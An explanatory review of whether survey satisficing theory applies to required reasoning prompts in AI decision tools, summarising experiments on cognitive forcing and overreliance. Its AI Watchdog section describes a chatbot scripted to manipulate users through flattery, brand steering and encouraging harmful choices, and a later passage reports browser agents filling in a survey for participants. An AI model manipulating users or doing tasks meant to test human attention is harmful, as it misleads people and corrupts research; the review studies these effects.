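# Does survey satisficing carry over to required reasoning prompts in AI decision tools?

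## What survey satisficing is and what it predicts for a required reasoning prompt

Survey satisficing means giving a merely acceptable answer, with less thought than the question needs. The economist Herbert Simon coined the verb "satisfice" in the 1950s, from "satisfy" and "suffice", to describe settling for a good-enough option instead of searching for the best one. Survey researchers adopted the idea in the 1980s because it seemed to explain why some respondents agree with almost any statement, tick the same box all the way down a page, or choose "don't know" on questions they would otherwise have answered.

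A required reasoning prompt is a step in a decision tool that makes the user give or form a reason before continuing. Designers add such steps to AI tools because users often accept AI advice without checking it. For example, a clerk in a company's finance office might handle staff expense claims using an AI system that reads each claim and recommends "pay" or "refuse". An empty box labelled "Reason for your decision" appears under the recommendation, and she can't submit her decision until she types something in it.

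The required reasoning box looks a lot like an open question near the end of a long questionnaire. Survey respondents often answer such questions with the least effort that will pass, so a sceptic can argue that the clerk will do the same, filling the box with "ok" and "as per policy" while bad claims go through. Whether this argument works depends on what the survey theory claims and on how much a clerk at work resembles a person answering a survey.

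### Krosnick's theory

The standard theory of survey satisficing comes from the psychologist Jon Krosnick. In *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), he proposed that when a question takes real mental work to answer well, some respondents settle for a satisfactory answer.

These respondents leave out some of the work of a careful answer, which Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, divided into four steps that researchers broadly agree on. The respondent works out what the question means, searches memory for relevant information, combines it into a single judgment, and reports that judgment by choosing one of the answers offered. Someone asked "How many times did you see a doctor last year?" has to decide whether the dentist counts, recall the visits, add them up, and pick the matching category. Krosnick's term for doing all four steps thoroughly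 is optimizing.

In weak satisficing, respondents take all four steps, but carelessly. For example, they might recall two visits and stop searching their memory. In strong satisficing, they skip the memory and judgment steps. They skim the question, look in its wording for a hint of an answer that would be easy to pick and defend, and give that answer. If they find no hint, they choose arbitrarily. Krosnick treated optimizing and strong satisficing as the two ends of a scale, with every degree of thoroughness in between.

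How much a respondent satisfices depends on task difficulty, ability and motivation. Obscure wording, facts that are hard to recall, a fast interviewer and distractions in the room all make the task harder. Ability includes skill at complex thinking and practice with the topic, since people who have already thought about a topic and formed a view need less effort to answer well. Motivation falls with fatigue and rises with the topic's importance to the respondent, the belief that the survey will do some good, and need for cognition, which is a person's measured tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking.

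Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, a systematic review of the research, put Krosnick's claim as a formula:

p(satisficing) = (a₁ × task difficulty) / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

The a's are weights. Nothing in the formula keeps the result below one, so it is better to read it as a claim about how the factors combine than as a probability anyone could calculate. The multiplication is the important part, because it means that a harder question increases satisficing most among respondents with little motivation. For example, if the weights and ability are all one and difficulty rises from 1 to 2, the result goes up by 1 for a respondent with motivation 1 and by 2 for a respondent with motivation 0.5.

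The evidence is better for the separate factors than for the way they combine. The review by Roberts and colleagues covers 141 articles from 1987 to 2015. Difficulty had a statistically significant effect on answers in 58 of the 78 articles that examined it, motivation in 39 of 57, and ability in 39 of 64. Sixty-four articles looked at more than one factor and so could have tested for a combined effect, but only half reported one. The theory has decent support, but researchers have not tried very hard to disprove it. Roberts and colleagues noticed that when results were negative, researchers tended to conclude that nobody was satisficing in that particular survey, rather than that the theory was wrong or incomplete.

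### The signs of low effort

Researchers can't observe a respondent's thinking directly, so they infer satisficing from how the person answers. The usual signs are answering quickly, giving every item in a list the same rating, agreeing with whatever the question asserts, favoring options in particular positions in a list, answering "don't know", skipping questions, and giving empty or very short answers to open-ended questions. Very few of the 141 articles measured effort more directly, for instance by asking people how hard they had tried.

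If a sign tracks low effort, it should appear more often where the task is harder and where respondents are less able or less motivated. "Don't know" answers mostly fit this prediction, with 24 articles supporting it and 8 contradicting it, as did effects of the order of the options (22 to 6). The evidence was more mixed for skipped questions (18 to 12), identical ratings (15 to 12), interview speed (10 to 8) and agreement (8 to 6). Only 8 articles used the length of open-ended answers. The two best-supported signs, "don't know" answers and order effects, have no obvious counterpart in a reason box. A manager could record how quickly the clerk's reasons arrive, how often they repeat and how short they are, but those signs have weak or scarce support.

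*Satisficing* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) used the 1980 General Social Survey, in which interviewers asked roughly a third of 1,468 American adults to rate the importance of thirteen qualities in a child, such as honesty and good manners. Almost 10% gave all thirteen the same rating, and another 10.9% did so for all but one or two. Less educated respondents varied their ratings less, as the theory predicts, but the correlation between education and the spread of a person's ratings was a modest 0.25. Some respondents who gave identical ratings may have thought hard and sincerely found every quality extremely important, and Krosnick and Alwin acknowledged that they had no clear-cut way to tell who was satisficing. They also expected parents to vary their ratings more than people without children, because the subject matters more to parents, but found no significant difference.

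### Forms of required reasoning prompt

Required reasoning prompts are a form of cognitive forcing, which is any design that makes users do something in the hope of getting them to think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI-assisted decisions to reduce overreliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is wrong. Their examples of forcing include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and asking a person to rule out an alternative. They expected stricter designs to make people think harder but also to seem more complex and less usable. A timer that delays the submit button is cognitive forcing too, but a user can wait it out while looking at her phone. A required reasoning prompt takes more effort, since she has to come up with a reason or at least a judgment of her own.

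The prompt in the expenses office could take several forms. The tool could hide its recommendation until the clerk has entered "pay" or "refuse" herself. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, lists committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's among the main types of forcing. The tool could require a written reason for every decision, whether or not she follows the AI, as Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) did in *Think Before You Accept* with students who received AI suggestions on their writing. It could make her reply to a warning that the system may be mistaken. It could ask for an override reason, which she gives only when she goes against the recommendation. It could also require an accountable justification, a written reason for departing from a guideline that is kept on file where colleagues can read it.

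These designs differ in what they ask of the user and what they withhold. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) reviewed 24 papers and collected 73 designs that deliberately made software harder to use. Most of the designs drew a contribution out of the user, restricted access to content, or changed the system's output. A reason box draws out a contribution. Hiding the recommendation until the clerk has decided both draws out a contribution and restricts access.

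### What the survey model predicts

The four steps Krosnick describes for a survey respondent translate fairly easily to the clerk. She reads the claim and the AI's recommendation, looks at the receipts and recalls the rules, weighs the two together, and writes down her reason. If she satisfices weakly, she hurries through all four steps and writes the first reason she thinks of, perhaps "under the limit". If she satisfices strongly, she never looks at the receipts and writes anything the box will accept.

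That is perfunctory compliance, meeting a requirement in form only. It should produce filler text ("ok", "asdf") or one stock phrase that the clerk uses for every claim. The clerk may also copy the AI's own explanation into the box, which is less conspicuous. In Krosnick's account, the strong satisficer looks to the wording of the question for an answer he could defend if asked, and a tool that prints its explanation next to an empty box gives him one.

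The theory also implies that satisficing should increase with repetition, because people tire. A user may write a real sentence for the first claim on Monday and type only a full stop for the two-hundredth on Friday. The survey evidence on fatigue is mixed. Krosnick cites work from the 1920s in which an option's position affected answers more as respondents tired, but also a later study of rating scales in which the effect was no stronger towards the end of the questionnaire.

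Difficulty is more worrying than tiredness. The AI might well be wrong about a hard claim, such as a receipt in a foreign currency under a rule with several exceptions, and the clerk ought to think hardest about it. But the theory predicts that she will give her least thorough reasons on such claims. If she is also bored, and the effects of boredom and difficulty multiply, she should take even less care on them.

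Chen and Gero ran into something like this when they built a chatbot interface that would not send a request until the user had typed at least twenty words. While refining it, they found the length requirement easy to bypass, so they stopped counting repeated words and rejected prompts that kept repeating the same sentence. They then tested this and five other designs on 24 people doing short writing tasks. All six raised workload, and some of the extra effort went into satisfying the constraint or managing the interface. The study was small and involved no accept-or-reject decisions, so it is evidence about how people treat the requirement but not about whether they catch bad advice.

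The survey model also predicts little beyond what people will write in the box. The sceptic's conclusion that bad claims will go through also requires assuming that people who write little have thought little.

### Where the comparison could fail

Krosnick and Alwin write that survey respondents often do a great deal of mental work "for little apparent reward". The clerk's situation differs, but not all of the differences make the prompt more effective.

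The clerk personally stands to gain or lose by the quality of the decision, because her name is on any bad payment the auditors find. Higher stakes should raise motivation, which by Krosnick's theory should reduce satisficing, so a careful clerk would be consistent with the theory. The result about parents is only a limited warning here, because parents presumably cared about the subject but stood to lose nothing by a careless rating. Survey research has looked more at interest in the topic than at personal stakes. In the review by Roberts and colleagues, 15 articles examined the personal importance of the topic, 8 accountability and 4 incentives.

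She may also be an expert. Somebody who has checked expenses for ten years recognises a duplicate receipt on sight and needs little thought to judge it, which in Krosnick's terms is high ability. Her reason may be quick and short because the thinking was easy, and it would then be mistaken for satisficing if judged by speed and length.

A survey respondent's whole task is to answer questions, but a claims clerk wants to clear her pile of claims before five o'clock, and the required reasoning box slows her down. She can care a lot about paying the right claims and still resent the time she spends explaining her decisions, so wanting to decide well doesn't necessarily make her want to write a good explanation.

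Surveys are run to collect answers, so a thin answer is bad data as soon as the respondent gives it. In the decision tool, the written reason may have some value as a record, but its main use is to make the clerk look again at her decision before she submits it. This difference affects what researchers can measure. Attitude questions have no correct answer to check against, so survey researchers mostly rely on indirect signs of satisficing (5 of the 141 articles used accuracy). With a decision tool, a researcher can include recommendations that she knows to be wrong and count how many the clerk accepts. She also has to count how many sound recommendations the clerk accepts, because a clerk who refuses everything shows no overreliance but rejects all the correct recommendations too. For this reason, Tao and colleagues treat reliance as appropriate only when people accept correct output and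 reject incorrect output.

In a survey, the easiest way to finish is to give a poor answer, but in an AI decision tool it may be to accept the AI's output. This is the difference most likely to do harm. Tao and colleagues point out that when an AI writing assistant offers a batch of suggestions and a single button, accepting them all takes one click, while accepting only some means evaluating and acting on each one. Many checking jobs give people a similar choice. In the *Bias in the Loop* experiment, 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports, and could accept each figure or flag it as incorrect. Anyone who wanted to finish quickly could accept the figures without reading the source table.

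Where the designer puts the prompt matters a great deal. If the clerk has to write a reason only when she goes against the AI, she can save effort by following it and writing nothing. That leaves no filler text to find, and overreliance may well rise. If every decision needs a reason, following the AI loses this advantage, because even a worthless reason takes about the same effort whether she agrees or disagrees. The closest parallel in survey research is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any assertion in a question, but a respondent who disagrees does not usually have to fill in an extra box.

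In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, says that professionals in high-stakes fields such as healthcare and law may be more willing to engage with friction, whereas people using consumer products typically abandon systems that make them think. This is an informed opinion, and the article reports no experiment on professionals that tests it. Even if professionals do tolerate friction, a doctor could put up with a reason box for years without writing anything useful in it. High stakes also do not guarantee that forcing designs will work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that came from AI recommendations.

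### Thin text and careless decisions

The sceptic also assumes that little writing means little thought. To help examine this, the table below shows the possible combinations of writing and thought. In each cell, the clerk has a taxi receipt in front of her that an employee has already claimed once. The AI has missed this and recommends "pay".

| | Careful decision | Careless decision |
|---|---|---|
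| **Thin text** | She compares the receipt with last month's claims, refuses payment and types "see receipt". | She accepts "pay" without opening the receipt and types "see receipt". |
| **Full text** | She finds the duplicate, refuses payment and writes two sentences on the date and the rule. | She accepts "pay" without opening the receipt and pastes in a paragraph of travel policy. |

In the top row the text is the same but the money goes to different places, so somebody who reads only the reasons cannot tell the two clerks apart. The sceptic's argument works only if nearly all thin text comes from the careless clerk, and at least one result makes this doubtful. Tao and colleagues found that students who had to justify each choice adopted fewer flawed suggestions from an AI, even though their justifications were often shallow. This shows that a prompt can improve decisions while much of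 the writing stays poor, although a group average does not show that the students who wrote the thinnest reasons were the ones who chose well. The benefit may come before any typing, when the clerk realises that she will have to give a reason, or simply from the loss of the one-click route.

The bottom right cell should concern people who hold the opposing view. Long, fluent reasons may reassure a manager, and a length requirement will produce more of them, but the paragraph of travel policy passes any length check.

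### Causes, signs and remedies

The claim that satisficing "carries over" to AI tools could mean that its causes do, so that difficulty, low ability and low motivation make tool users think less, as they do with survey respondents. It could also mean that its signs do, so that fast, repetitive or very short reasons identify careless users. The first claim could be true even where the signs mislead, as when an expert makes a good decision and types three words to explain it. Evidence for the signs is mixed even in surveys, and there is more reason to doubt them in AI tools, where users may be experts and the written reason is a by-product of the decision.

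Survey researchers try to reduce satisficing by motivating respondents or making good answers less work, and some plant trap questions to find the people who are not reading. A deliberately wrong recommendation is a fair equivalent of a trap question. Survey analysts can also drop careless respondents afterwards. In the data on children's qualities, as Krosnick and Alwin removed more of the unvarying raters, the negative correlation between valuing obedience and valuing independence strengthened from −0.12 to as far as −0.47, much closer to what earlier studies had found by making people rank the qualities. This remedy has no equivalent for the finance office, which cannot discard a careless approval once the money has left the account.

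Which remedy suits the clerk also depends on whether she is satisficing deliberately, a question the survey theory leaves open. Krosnick wrote as if respondents decide to save effort, but Roberts and colleagues note that research on judgment suggests much of this may be automatic. A reward for accuracy should help most if the clerk is deliberately saving effort, while an interruption should help most if she hasn't noticed that she stopped reading.

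The eight cases are ordered roughly by how closely the people in them resemble survey respondents. Paid online participants come first, then students working on their own writing, then clinicians, doctors and public officials, who have expertise, something at stake and their own work to finish. In each case, what people wrote or did to satisfy the prompt is a separate question from whether their decisions improved. The form of the prompt also varies between groups, so a difference between crowdworkers and doctors may come from the prompt's design rather than the people.

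## Online participants made to decide, wait or ask before seeing AI advice

Research on cognitive forcing in AI tools largely starts with *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. Earlier studies had found that people accept wrong AI advice even when it comes with an explanation. The researchers suspected that checking every explanation takes more effort than most people will spend, so users follow or ignore the AI based on a general impression of how good it is. Some studies suggested that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. If so, better explanations won't help much, and the tool has to make people think about each case.

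### The meal experiment

Judges and doctors are hard and expensive to recruit, so the researchers chose a task that anyone could attempt. They recruited participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each participant looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. Both choices came from lists of about ten, so someone clicking at random would pick the right ingredient about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1%.

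The AI was simulated, which let the researchers decide when it would be wrong. Each participant used two versions of the tool, answering twelve questions with each after a practice question. In each set of twelve, the AI identified the right ingredient on nine questions. On the other three, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second most carbohydrate. For example, it might miss the rice on a plate of chicken, rice and peas, and suggest replacing the peas.

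The experiment had three forcing designs. One hid the AI's suggestion until the participant clicked a button to ask for it. Another made participants choose for themselves first, then showed them the suggestion and let them change their answer. The third made participants wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, with a message that the AI was processing the image. For comparison, two other versions showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence figure when it was low. Another version had no AI.

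Participants were not asked for a reason, written or otherwise, in any of these designs. Later papers sometimes get this wrong. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), for instance, write that users had to consider explicitly why an AI suggestion might be wrong. Only the version in which people decided first counts as a required reasoning prompt. The experiment is therefore good evidence about forcing in general, but not about what people type into a box.

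### Fewer wrong acceptances, but no better total

The table shows how often the 199 participants in the analysis picked the right ingredient to remove, and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
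| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Making participants decide, wait or ask before seeing the AI's advice reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of correct answers when the advice was wrong. People with no AI still did much better on those questions. The effect was also weaker on the full decision, which included choosing the best replacement. When the advice was wrong, fully correct decisions rose from 3% to 9%, but overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

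Forcing made almost no difference over all the questions, probably because people also accepted less of the good advice. The paper doesn't report this drop directly, but the averages imply it. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, people must have accepted about 72% of the correct ones when the explanation appeared immediately and about 67% with forcing. A gain of 19 points on a quarter of the questions and a loss of 5 points on the rest nearly cancel out. This calculation is rough because it uses rounded figures, and the 5-point difference may be noise.

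Following the AI was a good strategy here. Someone who accepted every suggestion, the strategy requiring the least effort, would have found the right ingredient 75% of the time, compared with 57% for people with forcing. That would have beaten the average participant in every group, though the participants had no way of knowing this.

The designs may have worked partly by changing which response took the least effort. When participants had to click a button to see the advice, the quickest option was not to click, and those who didn't click couldn't follow wrong advice. When participants decided first, keeping their answer took less effort than changing it. Overreliance could fall in both cases without anyone thinking harder, and the paper doesn't report how often people clicked the button or changed their first answer. The 30-second wait is harder to explain this way, unless people answered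 before the time was up. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, which is some reason to think that they did more than change which response was easiest.

### Poor ratings and need for cognition

The paper's abstract says people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence for this is weaker than the abstract suggests. On five-point scales, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the versions with immediate explanations (2.95 against 2.64). But the differences in trust (3.72 against 3.91) and in wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) were not significant, and people found the task no more difficult with forcing. The evidence for a trade-off is mainly correlational. The more people trusted and liked the version they used, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. The designs could have caused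 that pattern, but it would also appear if trusting people follow AI advice more whatever the design.

The researchers also looked at need for cognition, which is one of Krosnick's sources of motivation and so allows a direct comparison between surveys and AI tools. People who score high tend to seek out more information and process it more deeply, while low scorers rely more on surface cues, such as whether a source is famous. The researchers split participants into a higher and a lower half based on their answers to four questions from the standard scale.

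Forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions under wrong advice from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a statistically significant change. The often-repeated finding that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think rests mainly on this result. But the two groups gained nearly the same amount on the simpler task of spotting the right ingredient (8% to 29% among high scorers and 9% to 26% among low scorers). The paper analyzes the groups separately and doesn't report a test of whether their gains differed. Forcing may well favor high scorers, but this experiment is weak evidence that low scorers benefit little.

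People who dislike effortful thinking (the low scorers) followed the AI less than others did, the opposite of what simple satisficing would predict. When the explanation appeared immediately, low scorers accepted 50% of the wrong suggestions and high scorers 77%. The low scorers more often picked a third ingredient that was also wrong (38% against 16%). They may have been clicking carelessly, but they also rated the task as more difficult, so some may have tried and failed.

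Later results on need for cognition are mixed. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) tested different styles of explanation on 288 online participants and found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between low and high scorers on the trait. They studied explanations, so their result doesn't directly contradict the one on forcing, but it is a reason not to rely on need for cognition to predict who will benefit from a tool.

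### Partial explanations and questions about a plan

Another way to make people think is to leave out part of the explanation, so they have to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments with paid participants recruited through Prolific. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. In both, the AI's suggestion came with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

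Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with the baseline, but full explanations reduced it more. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people need a gap in an explanation to make them think. Full explanations possibly did better because the explanations here were easy to check. Anyone can add up the lengths along a path, but they have to trust a figure for how similar two foods taste. When explanations are that easy to check, it may be better to give people everything they need than to make them work out the rest.

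In a later workshop paper, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), de Jong writes that participants engaged with forcing on problems they felt able to reason through alone and otherwise relied on the AI. That fits Krosnick's prediction about difficult tasks, but it could also be sensible, because someone who can't solve a problem may do better to follow an AI that is usually right.

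The 2026 experiment by Ghosh and colleagues tested something closer to a required reasoning prompt. They gave 214 Prolific participants five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan, either by choosing from a list or by typing an answer. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both kinds of questions, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

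Participants had to examine the assumptions behind only one step to continue, but many examined more, and the average was above one. In separate interviews with 12 people who thought aloud as they worked, both prompts often led participants to return to source material they had skimmed or ignored. Neither result looks like perfunctory compliance, but the main experiment offered a bonus for good feedback, and people tend to be more diligent when a researcher is listening.

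The effect on decisions is much less clear. Overreliance was lowest in the group that answered questions about assumptions and highest in the group that considered a change to the plan. This was the only statistically significant difference, so neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". The paper's conclusion that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance" therefore holds only in comparison with the plan-change prompt.

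In the raw figures, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback. But in a second analysis, which adjusted for the task and for individual differences, that group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the control group. The adjusted analysis also found better accuracy on drafts that contained errors than on clean ones, the reverse of the raw figures, so the researchers may have coded accuracy the wrong way round. If they did, the adjusted analysis supports the assumptions prompt. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the experiment shows that some prompts work better than others, but not that any of them works better than no prompt.

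Everyone, including the control group, had to write feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers counted anyone whose feedback didn't point out the planted error as overreliant. A participant who noticed the error but didn't bother to describe it would be counted the same as one who never saw it. The control group's required writing may also have prompted some thought and so made the other prompts look less useful.

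### Still answering a survey

Nearly all participants in these experiments resemble survey respondents in their stakes, expertise and goals. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos paid $2.50 for about 15 minutes of work, plus a $3 bonus to the best performer in each of three batches of participants. The bonuses averaged about 3.5 cents for each of the 260 people recruited. The task required little knowledge of nutrition, and participants didn't have to eat the meal. Those who wanted to earn a decent hourly rate had good reason to finish quickly.

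After an experiment on AI advice, an online participant's next job may well have been a survey. Zhang, Xu and Alvero questioned around 800 Prolific users for *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025). Zulkey reports in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (2024) that 40% of them had taken seven or more surveys in the previous 24 hours. An experiment on AI advice is just another questionnaire to people who take surveys that often.

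The researchers in the meal experiment removed 49 of their 260 recruits because those 49 had, on more than 55% of the questions, chosen an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. None of them had given a single correct answer. This looks like strong satisficing, and the researchers excluded these people as survey analysts would. The published results therefore describe forcing only among people who met a minimal standard of attention.

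These experiments show that a change in design can reduce careless acceptance among people with very little reason to care. They can't show whether survey satisficing carries over to AI tools, because their participants were working in conditions much like those of a survey. Staff with more at stake might respond better to the same design, or gain less from it because they were already checking. Forcing has failed in at least one experiment on psychiatric decisions.

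The length of the experiments might also cause some of the overreliance found in them. Studies of AI advice commonly ask for 20 to 50 decisions in a row. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, gave participants 50 short biographies and an AI's guess at each person's occupation. The guess was wrong once in every block of five. Half the conditions used a single session, and the other half sent participants one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. The final sample was 47 people, recruited through university mailing lists and a website for finding survey participants.

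People put in less effort as they went on. In a single session without explanations, their estimated time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. Overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block in most conditions, or roughly 13 points between the first block and the last. This looks like fatigue, although the breaks brought no clear improvement. Zhang and colleagues point out that people may come to trust an AI that is usually right. They also note that the short sessions annoyed participants, so the breaks may not have been restful. With so few people in four groups, the cause remains unclear.

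None of these participants faced a forcing design, so the experiment can't show whether the effect of forcing wears off. De Jong warns that it might, because users may learn to answer a repeated prompt without thinking, much as people dismiss a security warning they have seen many times. Twelve meals per version of the tool are also too few to test this.

### Answers written by chatbots

Survey researchers now have to worry about fluent paragraphs that the respondent did not write, as well as blank boxes and one-word answers. Estimates of how common these paragraphs are vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. In the survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 34% said they had used a chatbot to help with open-ended questions, but that includes people who only sometimes do so. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla and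 colleagues, 2025) reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. That is closer to an upper limit, since people copy and paste for other reasons. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 out of 100 researchers who had collected free text online reported seeing chatbot-written answers.

The most useful comparison comes from *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), which recorded what people typed, copied and pasted during a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. Participants were flagged if they copied survey text and pasted in a longer passage from elsewhere, pasted at least as many times as there were open questions, or admitted to using AI. On the same five-minute survey, these criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. They can't separate a person who asked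 a chatbot to fix their grammar from one who never read the question, but the gap is far too large to be measurement error. The meal experiment predates ChatGPT, and repeating it on MTurk today would involve a very different group of participants.

On one open question, the suspected chatbot answers had a median length of 31 words, against 12 for other answers, and covered four themes instead of one. Two raters also found the flagged participants' writing more polished and detailed. But only 67.4% of these participants passed a simple reading check, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. This gap shouldn't be attributed entirely to chatbots, because 41 of the 46 suspected users were on MTurk, where careless answers were already common. Still, a researcher who judged effort by length and polish would have rated the suspected chatbot users highest, even though they read less carefully than the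 other participants.

Completion time was no better for identifying chatbot use. Suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. A longer survey also did not make people more likely to use a chatbot. Xu and Malkin flagged 2% of Prolific participants on a ten-minute version, not significantly different from the 8% on the short one.

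Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on MTurk, but this did not restore thoughtful writing. They estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used a chatbot. Other poor answers also became more noticeable, with 29.4% of participants giving irrelevant answers or replies such as "yes" or "no" to open questions. One person answered a question about data policy with "traffic jam". Polite requests may work better with more cooperative people. No Prolific participant who had promised to avoid AI was flagged, although the drop from 8% could be chance. But in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), a Prolific experiment on relying too much on AI, researchers told participants not to use outside chatbots and still found pasted text that had probably come from them.

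People who submit chatbot-written text may still have thoughts of their own. The most common reason people gave Zhang, Xu and Alvero for using a chatbot was that they needed help expressing what they thought. A careful clerk could reasonably ask a chatbot to turn her short note into a proper sentence, but a careless one could get much the same sentence without opening the receipt. Before chatbots, a long, specific reason at least showed that somebody had spent time writing it. It no longer does, and a rule that demands longer reasons may mostly produce more pasted text.

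Deliberately wrong recommendations are still a better test than what participants write, but they work only if a person is making the decision. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked AI agents that can operate a web browser to fill in their survey. Perplexity's agent completed it in all ten attempts with a simple instruction and Claude's in five, while Gemini's refused every time. A participant could have an agent that complies make the initial decision and sit through the 30-second wait, as well as do the writing.

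## Online participants made to write a reply to warnings about a chatbot

Unlike the AI in the experiments on meals, networks and plans, which made unintentional mistakes, the chatbot in the *AI Watchdog* experiment was manipulative. The researchers, most of them at the MIT Media Lab, had built a tool that reads a conversation with a chatbot and warns the user about suspected manipulation. One group had to type a reply to every warning before they could continue. The researchers predicted before the experiment that requiring a reply would make the warnings protect people best. The warnings worked better without a required reply, but the groups were so small that this ranking is uncertain.

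### The scripted conversations

The researchers recruited 150 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned them to five groups of 30. Everyone had the same two conversations with a chatbot, first to plan a week in Paris and then to research the pros and cons of social media for a work presentation. The language model GPT-4o wrote the chatbot's 28 messages live. It had instructions to manipulate the user in ten of them, at fixed points.

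The chatbot used five kinds of manipulation, each once per conversation. It flattered the user, favored one brand over another, claimed human memories (such as the smell of bread), raised a topic nobody had asked about, and encouraged something harmful (such as putting clients' names in the presentation). After each of these messages, the participant had a choice to make. For example, the chatbot called one Paris hotel "a boutique gem" and described the other in a single flat sentence. The first hotel cost more and had lower Google ratings, which participants could check.

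The hotel was clearly a worse choice, but some of the chatbot's other suggestions weren't. For example, when the chatbot flattered the user before making a suggestion, accepting it may have done no harm. The main result therefore measures how often people went along with a manipulative chatbot, which isn't quite the same as how often they chose badly. The conversations also included choices after ordinary messages, but the paper doesn't report how often people followed the chatbot on those, so the warnings may have made people more likely to refuse any suggestion.

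### What the written reply asked for

Two groups read a briefing on the five kinds of manipulation before they started, and one of them also had to write an example of a manipulative message. Two other groups got no briefing but received warnings during the conversation. An animated dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected type of manipulation, and asked a question about what the chatbot had just written. One of these groups could dismiss the question with a click, while the other had to type an answer before continuing the conversation. The fifth group, the control, had no help.

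The reply had no minimum length, required content or right answer, so "ok" would have been enough. The requirement was also looser than the clerk's "Reason for your decision", because participants had to respond to a question about the conversation rather than defend a choice.

Each participant had to reply to about 13 warnings in 28 messages, a figure implied by the paper's averages for missed manipulations and false alarms. Nearly four of the 13 came after messages that were supposed to contain no manipulation. Most of these were probably false alarms, since two researchers who checked a sample of the conversations each found manipulation in only 2 of 99 such messages. Participants who had written a thoughtful reply to a false alarm had some reason to write a shorter one next time.

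### Compliance fell, but hardly anyone flagged anything

Participants could also click a flag on any message they thought was manipulative.

| Group | Followed the chatbot's steer | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning in the moment | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning in the moment with compulsory reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

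Only the warning without a reply differed significantly from the control group. Its effect on the hotel choice was large: half the control group picked the worse hotel, compared with 13% of the people who got this warning. The 8.7-point drop with the compulsory reply was not statistically significant. A direct comparison of the two warnings found no significant difference either, so there is no clear evidence that requiring a reply made the warning less effective.

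Flagging was close to zero in all five groups. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the differences between groups were not significant. The group that had to write replies flagged two of 300 manipulative messages (0.7%). When asked afterwards how much manipulation there had been, all five groups gave similar answers, near the middle of the scale.

The researchers take this as a sign that recognizing manipulation and resisting it are separate. That may be right, but the flag is a poor measure of recognition for people who had just read a warning about which kind of manipulation to suspect, because they may have seen no point in reporting it.

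### Nobody reported on the replies

The researchers required a written reply because they thought that clicks give little evidence of reflection. Yet the paper doesn't report what people wrote. It gives no examples, lengths or typing times, and doesn't mention anyone judging whether the replies were thoughtful. The compulsory reply did not detectably improve decisions, but without information about the replies, the experiment is not evidence that people fill such boxes with rubbish.

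### Chance and missing answers

The compulsory reply may have done no harm. People who had to write followed the chatbot 9.3 points more often than people who could dismiss the warning. A 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the averages and spreads in the paper, runs from about 1 point in favor of the reply to about 20 points against it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 9.3 points, the study would have needed roughly 73 people in each group instead of 30. A large benefit from the reply looks unlikely, but a small benefit, no effect and serious harm are all still possible.

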